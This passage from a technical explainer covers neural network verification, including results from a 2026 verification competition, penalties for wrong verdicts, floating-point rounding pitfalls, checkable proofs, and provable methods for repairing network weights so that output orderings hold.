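Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to make more of its ReLUs unstable without changing its outputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 problems in the benchmark built from these rewritten networks and their originals, but PyRAT settled only 94.

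The type of layer matters too. The traffic-sign networks replace many values with +1 or −1, according to their sign. No tool proved any property of these networks, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties.

### Attempts at larger models

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. CROWN needs a network's weights and large matrices of coefficients for its bounds, and standard implementations keep both on one graphics processor. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) divided them between two processors.

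Their largest test network had one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and about a billion weights, which took up 4 GB. Splitting the weights and the coefficients across two processors reduced peak memory from 26.8 GB on one processor to 13.5 GB on each. This test measured the memory needed to compute bounds and did not prove a safety property of the network.

The split also makes the bounds looser in deeper networks, because the program uses simple intervals for some hidden neurons. Like separate bounds on two logits, these intervals don't account for what the neurons have in common, and the errors compound from layer to layer. In a six-layer network, the final bounds moved by as much as 792, which would make most orderings impossible to prove.

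Vorobyov and Ilyushin's other method divides only the stored weights across processors and reassembles them one layer at a time. Its bounds are identical to those from a single processor, and it reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. The saving disappears once the solver splits problems into cases, because it must store adjustable slopes for the ReLUs in every case. For one small digit classifier, the weights took up 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB.

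With this second method, they proved one robustness property of a CIFAR-100 network without any splits. A run on a single processor proved the same property using slightly less memory. The experiments therefore show a way to fit wider networks into memory, but they do not yet include a proof that was previously infeasible.

Work on language models covers even less of the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses individual attention layers of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on inputs of eight tokens (words or word fragments). For perturbations of 0.001 in the second layer, its method certified 47.9% of cases for one property, while CROWN certified 0.2%. These results don't cover the order of the model's final logits. To prove that one next token always ranks first in a vocabulary of 128,000, a solver would have to follow the perturbation through every layer and then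 prove 127,999 comparisons. The developers of the solver NeuralSAT have proposed ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models.

Solvers usually have to give up completeness on large networks, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. Another option is to verify only a small part of the system. In the competition's sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the solver analyses only a small classifier that reads 30 of them. The property is a single ordering literal, which requires the positive class to outrank the negative one throughout a box containing several rewordings of a sentence, such as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these properties and found counterexamples to 662. But the box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may not reveal a question that the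 classifier would get wrong. A proof also does not cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the box.

### Wrong answers

A correct verdict in the competition earns 10 points, and an incorrect one costs 150. In the 2026 main track, five of the 13 tools received no penalties: Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright. The others received the following:

| Tool | Penalties |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
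| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These numbers overstate how often the tools got the verdict wrong, because they include missing counterexamples. Agate's developer, for instance, blames a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples the tool reported. A tool with such a bug can correctly report that a property is false but fail to give a valid counterexample.

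False proofs are more dangerous and harder to detect. The organisers can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually don't know in advance whether a property holds. They can therefore reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no other tool proved more than 111. ACT took first place without a penalty, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT was also penalized elsewhere and did much worse on CIFAR-100, where it proved 35 properties to α,β-CROWN's 127, so its perfect score is best treated as unconfirmed.

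A tool can also avoid penalties without proving its results. SobolBox searches for extreme outputs by sampling and optimization, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds stay within the permitted range. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound. SobolBox reported that 115 of the ACAS Xu properties hold and received no penalty on that benchmark. NNV and n2v also include statistical methods that give only probabilistic guarantees.

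Some benchmarks address the problem by using networks constructed to have known answers. One encodes 100 logical formulas, half satisfiable and half not, as ReLU networks, so the organisers know every correct verdict. Four tools got all 100 right. Another, SoundnessBench, which follows a 2024 proposal by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, trains networks to have counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find.

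α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60 SoundnessBench problems correctly, finding 45 counterexamples and proving 14 properties. Its only penalty in the main track was on the remaining problem, in a benchmark that its own team had designed. NeuralSAT received eight penalties there. CORA and PyRAT received none, but CORA found no counterexamples and PyRAT found only seven, so they left most of the problems unsettled.

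Vibecheck's clean record is notable because Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, wrote the program. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University used the agent for two months. The tool's clean record and second place overall are good evidence that it works well on problems like these, but a rare bug could still produce a false proof that no other tool contradicts.

### Near-ties and rounding

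Even a solver without bugs can give a misleading answer when two logits are almost equal. Computers often store logits as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are about 0.00006 apart near 900. If the exact logits are y0 = 900.00001 and y1 = 900.00002, both round to 900, so the ordering y0 < y1 holds in exact arithmetic but fails on the computer.

The order of addition can matter as well. Suppose y0 is 0.5 and y1 is the sum of 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000. The exact sum is 1, so class 1 should be the top class. But a 32-bit floating-point calculation that adds the numbers in this order loses the 1 and returns 0, which makes class 0 the top class. If it adds the two large numbers first, it returns 1. Real networks rarely involve such extreme values, but different processors can add the same terms in different orders, so the top class in a near-tie may depend on the hardware.

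Rounding also affects the solver's own calculations. Exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, so Reluplex limited its rounding errors instead. Every 5,000 main update steps, it measured the accumulated error and, if this exceeded one millionth, recalculated its equations from the originals. Most experiments needed at most two corrections. These corrections limit the error but do not guarantee soundness.

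A safer method is to prove a margin. If rounding changes each logit by at most 0.001, an exact proof that y1 exceeds y0 by more than 0.002 also guarantees the ordering on the computer. The solver must also round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers state that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. That statement does not cover graphics processors, and in the 2026 competition PyRAT ran on a machine with one.

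The competition used to handle rounding by allowing counterexamples to violate the query slightly. Ladner and colleagues explain that this could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. Suppose that x must lie between 0 and 1, and that

y1 − y0 = 1.00005 − x.

For every permitted input, y1 − y0 is at least 0.00005, so y0 < y1 holds. The inequality fails at x = 1.0001, and a checker with an input tolerance of 0.0001 would accept that point as a counterexample.

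Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the query exactly, which rules out x = 1.0001. The tolerance now applies only to the output. A tool could still get full points for a false counterexample such as x = 1, where the logits differ by only 0.00005, but that answer could not overrule another tool's proof. The organisers' software for running the network also rounds, so even a counterexample that passes without any tolerance may be false in exact arithmetic.

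### Proofs that another program can check

Others can check an "unsatisfiable" verdict only if the solver records why each case is impossible. A Farkas certificate can record this for a single case.

The small network from the discussion of branch and bound shows what a record of several cases could look like. Its property is y0 < y1, and the difference y1 − y0 equals 0.25 + x when x ≥ 0 and 0.25 − x when x ≤ 0. A counterexample would need a difference of at most 0. The proof has two cases:

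- If x ≥ 0, then 0.25 + x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ 0. Adding these gives 0.25 ≤ 0.
- If x ≤ 0, then 0.25 − x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0. Adding these also gives 0.25 ≤ 0.

A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input, that the inequalities describe the network correctly, and that each sum is a contradiction. It can be much simpler than the solver, which makes it easier to inspect for bugs.

Proofs can be difficult to record and check because each split adds a case with its own contradiction. Reluplex made 1.5 million splits for property 1, so its proof would contain roughly 1.5 million contradictions. Modern solvers that examine thousands of cases at once can produce very long proofs in minutes.

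Katz and colleagues suggested checkable proofs in 2017, and several groups, including NeuralSAT's developers, have since worked on producing them. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal. Until then, agreement between independently written solvers is useful evidence, but the solvers may share a bound-propagation library, as SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN do, and therefore any mistakes in it.

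## Changing the weights so that the ordering holds

When a solver finds a counterexample, engineers can change the network's weights so that its own logits obey the rule.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a method that finds the smallest sufficient change to one layer and proves that the change works. The method uses linear programming, which minimizes a quantity while satisfying linear inequalities.

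### A repair in the last layer

The last layer is the easiest to repair because no ReLU comes after it. Suppose that its inputs at some x are h = (1, 2), and that the logits are

y0 = 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3 and y1 = 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

A rule requires y1 < y0 at this x. Let a and b be the changes to the two weights of y0, and c and d the changes to the two weights of y1. After the repair,

y0 − y1 = −1 + a + 2b − c − 2d.

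The difference y0 − y1 is linear in the changes, so a linear program can handle it, but not with the strict inequality y0 − y1 > 0. The changes would have to contribute more than 1 in total, and there is no smallest number greater than 1. With ≥ instead of >, the program would return a tie. Engineers therefore require a margin, such as y0 − y1 ≥ 0.1, so the changes must contribute at least 1.1.

To keep the largest change as small as possible, the program raises both weights of y0 and lowers both weights of y1 by the same amount δ. Together these changes raise y0 relative to y1 by 6δ, so δ = 1.1/6, or about 0.183. The new logits are 3.55 and 3.45. If the program instead minimizes the sum of the changes, it changes only one of the weights on the larger input, by 0.55.

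The same weights also apply to every other input. Suppose another input gives h = (1, 3), with logits of 4 and 5, and class 1 is correct. The first repair changes these logits to about 4.73 and 4.27, which makes the prediction wrong. Engineers can prevent this by adding the second input to the program, with the requirement that y1 stay ahead by 0.1. But the largest weight change then rises from 0.183 to 0.75, which may cause errors at inputs they did not list.

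### Separating a weight's two jobs

In earlier layers, a weight does two jobs. It affects the value that a neuron passes on, and it helps determine which inputs make the neuron active. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a small network whose output, for x between 0 and 2, is

−ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

Changing the second neuron's weight from 1 to 2 turns it into ReLU(2x − 1). Its output becomes steeper, but the neuron also becomes active from x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. The network's output is therefore not a linear function of the weight, and finding a repair for even one layer is NP-hard. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier exact method repaired only three points of an ACAS Xu network in a few days.

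The method keeps two copies of the weights. The activation copy never changes and only determines which ReLUs are active. The value copy uses those ReLU states to compute the logits. If a neuron is active in the activation copy, the value copy passes on its own weighted sum for that neuron unchanged, even if the sum is negative. The copies start out identical, so the two-copy network initially gives the same outputs as the original.

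The repair changes one layer of the value copy:

1. Choose a layer and a list of inputs, with linear requirements on the logits at each input.
2. Run the network on each input, and calculate how fast each logit changes with each value weight in the chosen layer.
3. Use these rates to write the new logits as linear functions of the weight changes.
4. Find the smallest changes that meet all the requirements, and add them to the value copy.

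Suppose that the small network must output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. Its original outputs are −0.5 and −1. If p and q are the changes to the two neurons' weights and r is the change to the second neuron's bias, the new outputs are

−0.5 − 0.5p and −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q + r.

The smallest total change is p = 0.6, q ≈ 1.133 and r = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

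If the program finds a solution, the repaired network meets every requirement at the listed inputs, and no smaller change to that layer's value copy would do so. If it proves that none exists, no change to that layer's value copy can meet them all. These guarantees also hold for smooth activation functions such as tanh, because the value copy replaces each function with its tangent line at the point the activation copy determines.

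This kind of repair can make the output jump. In the repaired example, the second neuron still switches on at x = 1, but its value there is now 1.133 instead of 0, so the output jumps from −1.6 just below x = 1 to about −0.47 just above it. The original network had no jumps. Repairing the last layer instead avoids this problem.

### From corners to whole regions

In a ReLU network, the activation copy divides the inputs into linear regions, each with a fixed set of active ReLUs. Changing the value copy does not move these regions. Within each region, y0 − y1 is a linear function of the input, and every point is a weighted average of the corners. So if y0 − y1 is at least 0.1 at every corner, it is at least 0.1 throughout the region.

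This reduces a requirement on infinitely many inputs to a finite list of corners. For example, suppose the original small network must output a value between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. This interval contains parts of two linear regions, which meet at x = 1. The program lists x = 1 twice, once with each region's ReLU states, because the repaired output might jump there. Changing the first neuron's weight by −0.2 is enough to meet the requirement.

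The difficulty is the number of regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results suggesting that it grows roughly as mⁿ for m neurons and n input dimensions. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, so this estimate gives about 90,000 regions for a two-dimensional slice of the input space and 2.4 trillion for the whole space. The method they use to find the regions of such a network works in at most two dimensions, so they repair the network's behavior on lines and flat slices.

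### Rules with "or"

A linear program requires all its inequalities to hold at once. Local robustness and the CIFAR-100 group rule already have this form. For the head-on rule, engineers must first choose which turn should outrank "clear of conflict" at each listed input.

When a rule contains an "or", choosing the wrong inequality to enforce can make a possible repair look impossible. Suppose one rule requires "y0 < y1 or y0 < y2" at an input where h = (1, 2), and another requires y1 < y0 at an input where h = (2, 4). If the last layer has no biases, every logit at the second input is twice its value at the first. Choosing y0 < y1 therefore contradicts the second rule, but choosing y0 < y2 does not.

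FindSatConstraint would not detect this conflict, because it handles each input separately and ignores the weights the inputs share. A complete repair method has to account for combinations of choices across all the inputs. A mixed-integer program can do this, but solving it may take exponential time.

### How the ACAS Xu experiment handled property 8

Property 8 permits only clear of conflict or weak left as the top class, and one ACAS Xu network violates it. To simplify the repair of that network, Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced the five-dimensional input region with ten randomly selected flat slices that contained violations. They also required the top class at each corner to be whichever of the two permitted advisories the original network scored higher.

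They state that any network that meets this stricter requirement also satisfies property 8. That is true at the corners, but it doesn't follow for the rest of a region if its corners have different required advisories. Here is a made-up region with two such corners:

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Strong left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner A | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Corner B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Midpoint | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

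Both corners satisfy the property, but the network selects strong left at the midpoint. Choosing a single permitted advisory for each whole region would close this gap in the proof. That advisory would only need to outrank the three forbidden ones, since the order of the two permitted ones doesn't matter.

The repair took 21 seconds and covered more than 150,000 corners. The program found a solution only for the last layer, though different choices of advisory might have worked for the others.

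Sotoudeh and Thakur then tested the repaired network on 5,466 counterexamples that they had not used for the repair. The repair corrected 5,176 but not the other 290, so the network still violates property 8. The repair caused no errors on another 5,466 points where the original network was correct.

### Accuracy and time

Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired two image classifiers. The first was SqueezeNet, which has 727,626 parameters. On the nine classes in the test, it correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs but only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult ones. The repair had to make the network classify all 752 correctly.

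The second network recognized 96.5% of handwritten digits, but only about 20% when fog obscured them. Its repair covered 100 lines, each running from a clean image to its foggy version, so it included every amount of fog in between.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used fine-tuning as the comparison method, which continues ordinary training on the inputs to be repaired. They used two settings for each image task. The accuracy losses are in percentage points, measured on ordinary images or on points that the original network got right.

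| Repair set | Method | Accuracy lost elsewhere | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 752 photographs | Provable Repair, best layer | 5.3 | 8.5 minutes |
| 752 photographs | Fine-tuning | 15.4 or 13.4 | 82 or 153 minutes |
| 100 fog lines | Provable Repair, second layer | 2.4 | 11 minutes |
| 100 fog lines | Provable Repair, last layer | 5.9 | 18 seconds |
| 100 fog lines | Fine-tuning | 31.4 or 3.2 | 3 or 2 seconds |
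| 10 ACAS Xu slices | Provable Repair, last layer | 0 | 21 seconds |
| 10 ACAS Xu slices | Fine-tuning | 11.9 | Stopped after 78 minutes |

The choice of layer matters a great deal. For the 752 photographs, the worst successful repair lowered accuracy by 58.8 percentage points. Two of the ten layers had no repair, and the solver timed out on another. The figure of 5.3 is slightly optimistic, because Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best layer using the same images on which they measured the loss. Trying all ten layers one after another took more than four hours.

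Fine-tuning did better on the fog task than on the others. With the better setting, it raised accuracy on new foggy digits from 19.5% to 79.5%, compared with 65.5% for the last-layer repair, and lost less accuracy on clean digits. But fine-tuning used only sampled points along the lines, so it gives no guarantee for the points in between.

### Training with a correctness loss

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) trains the whole network to satisfy the rules. Training normally minimizes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. ART adds a correctness loss, which measures how far the logits are from satisfying the rules. For the rule y0 < y1, this loss is (y0 − y1)/√2 when y0 is larger, and 0 otherwise. ART uses the larger of the two losses for conditions joined by "and", and the smaller for conditions joined by "or".

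ART can therefore train on rules with "or" directly. In the head-on encounter with logits [900, 100, 300, 140, 500], the losses for the four turns are about 566, 424, 537 and 283. The overall loss is the smallest of these, 283, so training raises the logit for strong right, the turn closest to first place, and lowers the logit for clear of conflict. If another turn becomes closer as the weights change, training can switch to it.

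To cover a whole region, ART computes sound bounds on the logits and uses the largest loss that these bounds allow. If this is zero, the property holds throughout the region. (A tie also gives a loss of zero, so strict orderings again need a margin.)

Lin and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that decides whether a car should report or ignore a nearby object. Report must outrank ignore for objects ahead that are stationary or approaching. The initial bounds are −4.25 to 6.25 for report and 0.125 to 7.625 for ignore, so the largest possible loss is (7.625 + 4.25)/√2, or about 8.4. Halving the range of both inputs gives four smaller boxes with tighter bounds, which lowers the largest loss to about 6.5 without changing the weights. The program keeps splitting the worst boxes and adjusting the weights. In this example, the loss reached zero after 11 rounds, with 76 boxes.

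The splitting also helped on ACAS Xu, where Lin and colleagues made all 36 unsafe networks safe with it and 34 without it. Training with splitting took just over a minute per network on average. In the worst case, the retrained network agreed with the original on 90.4% of test points.

Training may not bring the loss to zero. It reduces the combined loss through small changes to the weights, so it can get stuck where no small change helps, even though some rules are still unproved. The accuracy loss can also pull the weights in the opposite direction from the correctness loss. On the Collision Detection benchmark, ART got stuck with 19 of the 500 rules unproved.

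### Alternating verification and retraining

Another approach uses a solver to search for a counterexample. If the solver finds one, the engineers add it to the training data with a permitted output, retrain the network, and search again. They stop when the solver proves the property, so the final network satisfies it, provided that the solver is sound.

The loop may never end, because each round of training corrects only a finite number of inputs. The network can still break the rule between two corrected inputs, and training on a point there may only move the violation into a smaller gap. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) proves that such loops end for some simpler machine-learning models, but shows that they need not end in a more general setting. It leaves the question open for neural networks.

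Lin and colleagues trained eight ACAS Xu networks, together covering all ten properties, on counterexamples found by a solver. They stopped after 20 passes through the data because the results were no longer improving. Most of the networks still violated their properties, and some lost a lot of accuracy. Training on 5,000 points sampled from the properties' input regions also failed in most cases. Lin and colleagues ran this comparison to support their own method, so counterexample training might do better with more careful tuning.

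### Keeping the original architecture

Provable Repair produces a network with two sets of weights, which adds some computation and doesn't fit software designed for ordinary networks. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) change the original weights instead. Their program, APRNN, adds conditions that fix whether each ReLU in the part of the network under repair is active or inactive at each listed input. The logits are then linear in the changes, provided that the program changes the weights of only one layer at a time. In the same step, it can also change the biases of that layer and all later ones.

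These conditions make the linear program stricter than the original task, so it may have no solution even when a repair exists that would switch one of the ReLUs. In return, the method runs in polynomial time.

To repair a whole region, APRNN requires each ReLU to have the same state at every corner. The network is then linear across the region, so correcting the output at the corners corrects it everywhere in the region. In one of the paper's examples, the output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for x from 1.5 to 3, but one neuron, ReLU(x − 2), switches on inside that interval. Correcting only the two ends leaves an output of about 0.53 at x = 2. APRNN first changes the neuron to ReLU(0.75x − 2.25), which switches on only at x = 3, the end of the interval. It then adjusts the last layer, and the output rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.4.

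This method doesn't need a list of the network's linear regions, so it can handle a five-dimensional ACAS Xu box using its 32 corners. It is impractical for a box around an image, because each additional input doubles the number of corners. Making the network linear over a large region could also remove detail that it needs for accurate predictions.

Tao and colleagues applied APRNN to ACAS Xu and to large image networks such as ResNet152. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, extends provable repair to vision transformers, also without changing the architecture. The repair guarantees correct predictions for the images in the repair set, but not for other images.

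### Provable fairness repair

In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) repair classifiers that treat similar people differently. For each person in a repair set, they consider everyone who differs only in protected attributes, such as gender or age. They can also allow small differences in the other attributes. The repaired network must make the same prediction for everyone in this group.

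With two classes, this means that either y0 < y1 for the whole group or y1 < y0 for the whole group. Like monotonicity, this requirement compares different inputs, so a safe-ordering constraint can't express it.

Ma and colleagues' program, ProF, first trains the earlier layers to produce similar values across each group. It then computes bounds on these values and uses a mixed-integer program to find new weights for the last layer. A solution guarantees consistent predictions for every group in the repair set.

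For other people, the evidence comes from tests. Ma and colleagues report an average reduction in unfairness of 95.9% on the full datasets and 93.2% across the whole input space. The best earlier methods achieved 71.4% and 72.7%.

### Proving what an edit did

Many repair methods offer no proof. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, estimate which neurons contribute most to a fault, then adjust them with an evolutionary search. They count a repair as successful if the measured rate of violations falls below a threshold and accuracy stays high enough. In their tests, accuracy usually fell by less than two percentage points. They argue that constraint-solving methods often struggle with larger networks.

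Even extensive testing can miss a remaining fault. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, built a network with two inputs and disabled some of its neurons to remove one of its skills. The skill was absent at all 40,401 points of a test grid and at 300 random inputs. A solver then found an input where the skill remained, in a band 0.0006 wide.

No finite set of such tests can certify the removal of a skill, even if the tester chooses each test after seeing the earlier results. A faulty network could pass every test and still have the skill in a narrow gap between the test points. The theorem that establishes this limit does not cover random testing or methods that examine the weights.

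Uddin and colleagues therefore use solvers to prove that an edited network lacks one skill throughout a region and still has another skill throughout a second region. They proved this for small ReLU networks and a small transformer. The method checks a given edit rather than choosing one, and it requires an exact definition of the skill. They acknowledge that real harmful capabilities may have no such definition.

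### Checks after a repair

Changing the weights invalidates earlier proofs about the network. If a solver proved properties 3 and 4 before engineers repaired the network to satisfy property 8, the engineers need to prove both again or include them in the repair.

Rounding can also undo a repair. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* notes that repair tools usually search over continuous values and round the result. In the worked example from the last layer, the repair changes the four weights from 1, 1, 2 and 1 to about 1.18, 1.18, 1.82 and 0.82. If a device can store only multiples of 0.5, rounding restores the original weights and the violation returns.

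Searching directly over the weights that a device can store would avoid this, but it is hard. The same paper considers repairs to ReLU networks that may change only a limited number of weights, and places the problem one level above NP in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes. This is difficult because a program must both find a set of changes and show that no input breaks the rule afterwards. It takes less computation to round the repaired weights and then run the solver on the rounded network.
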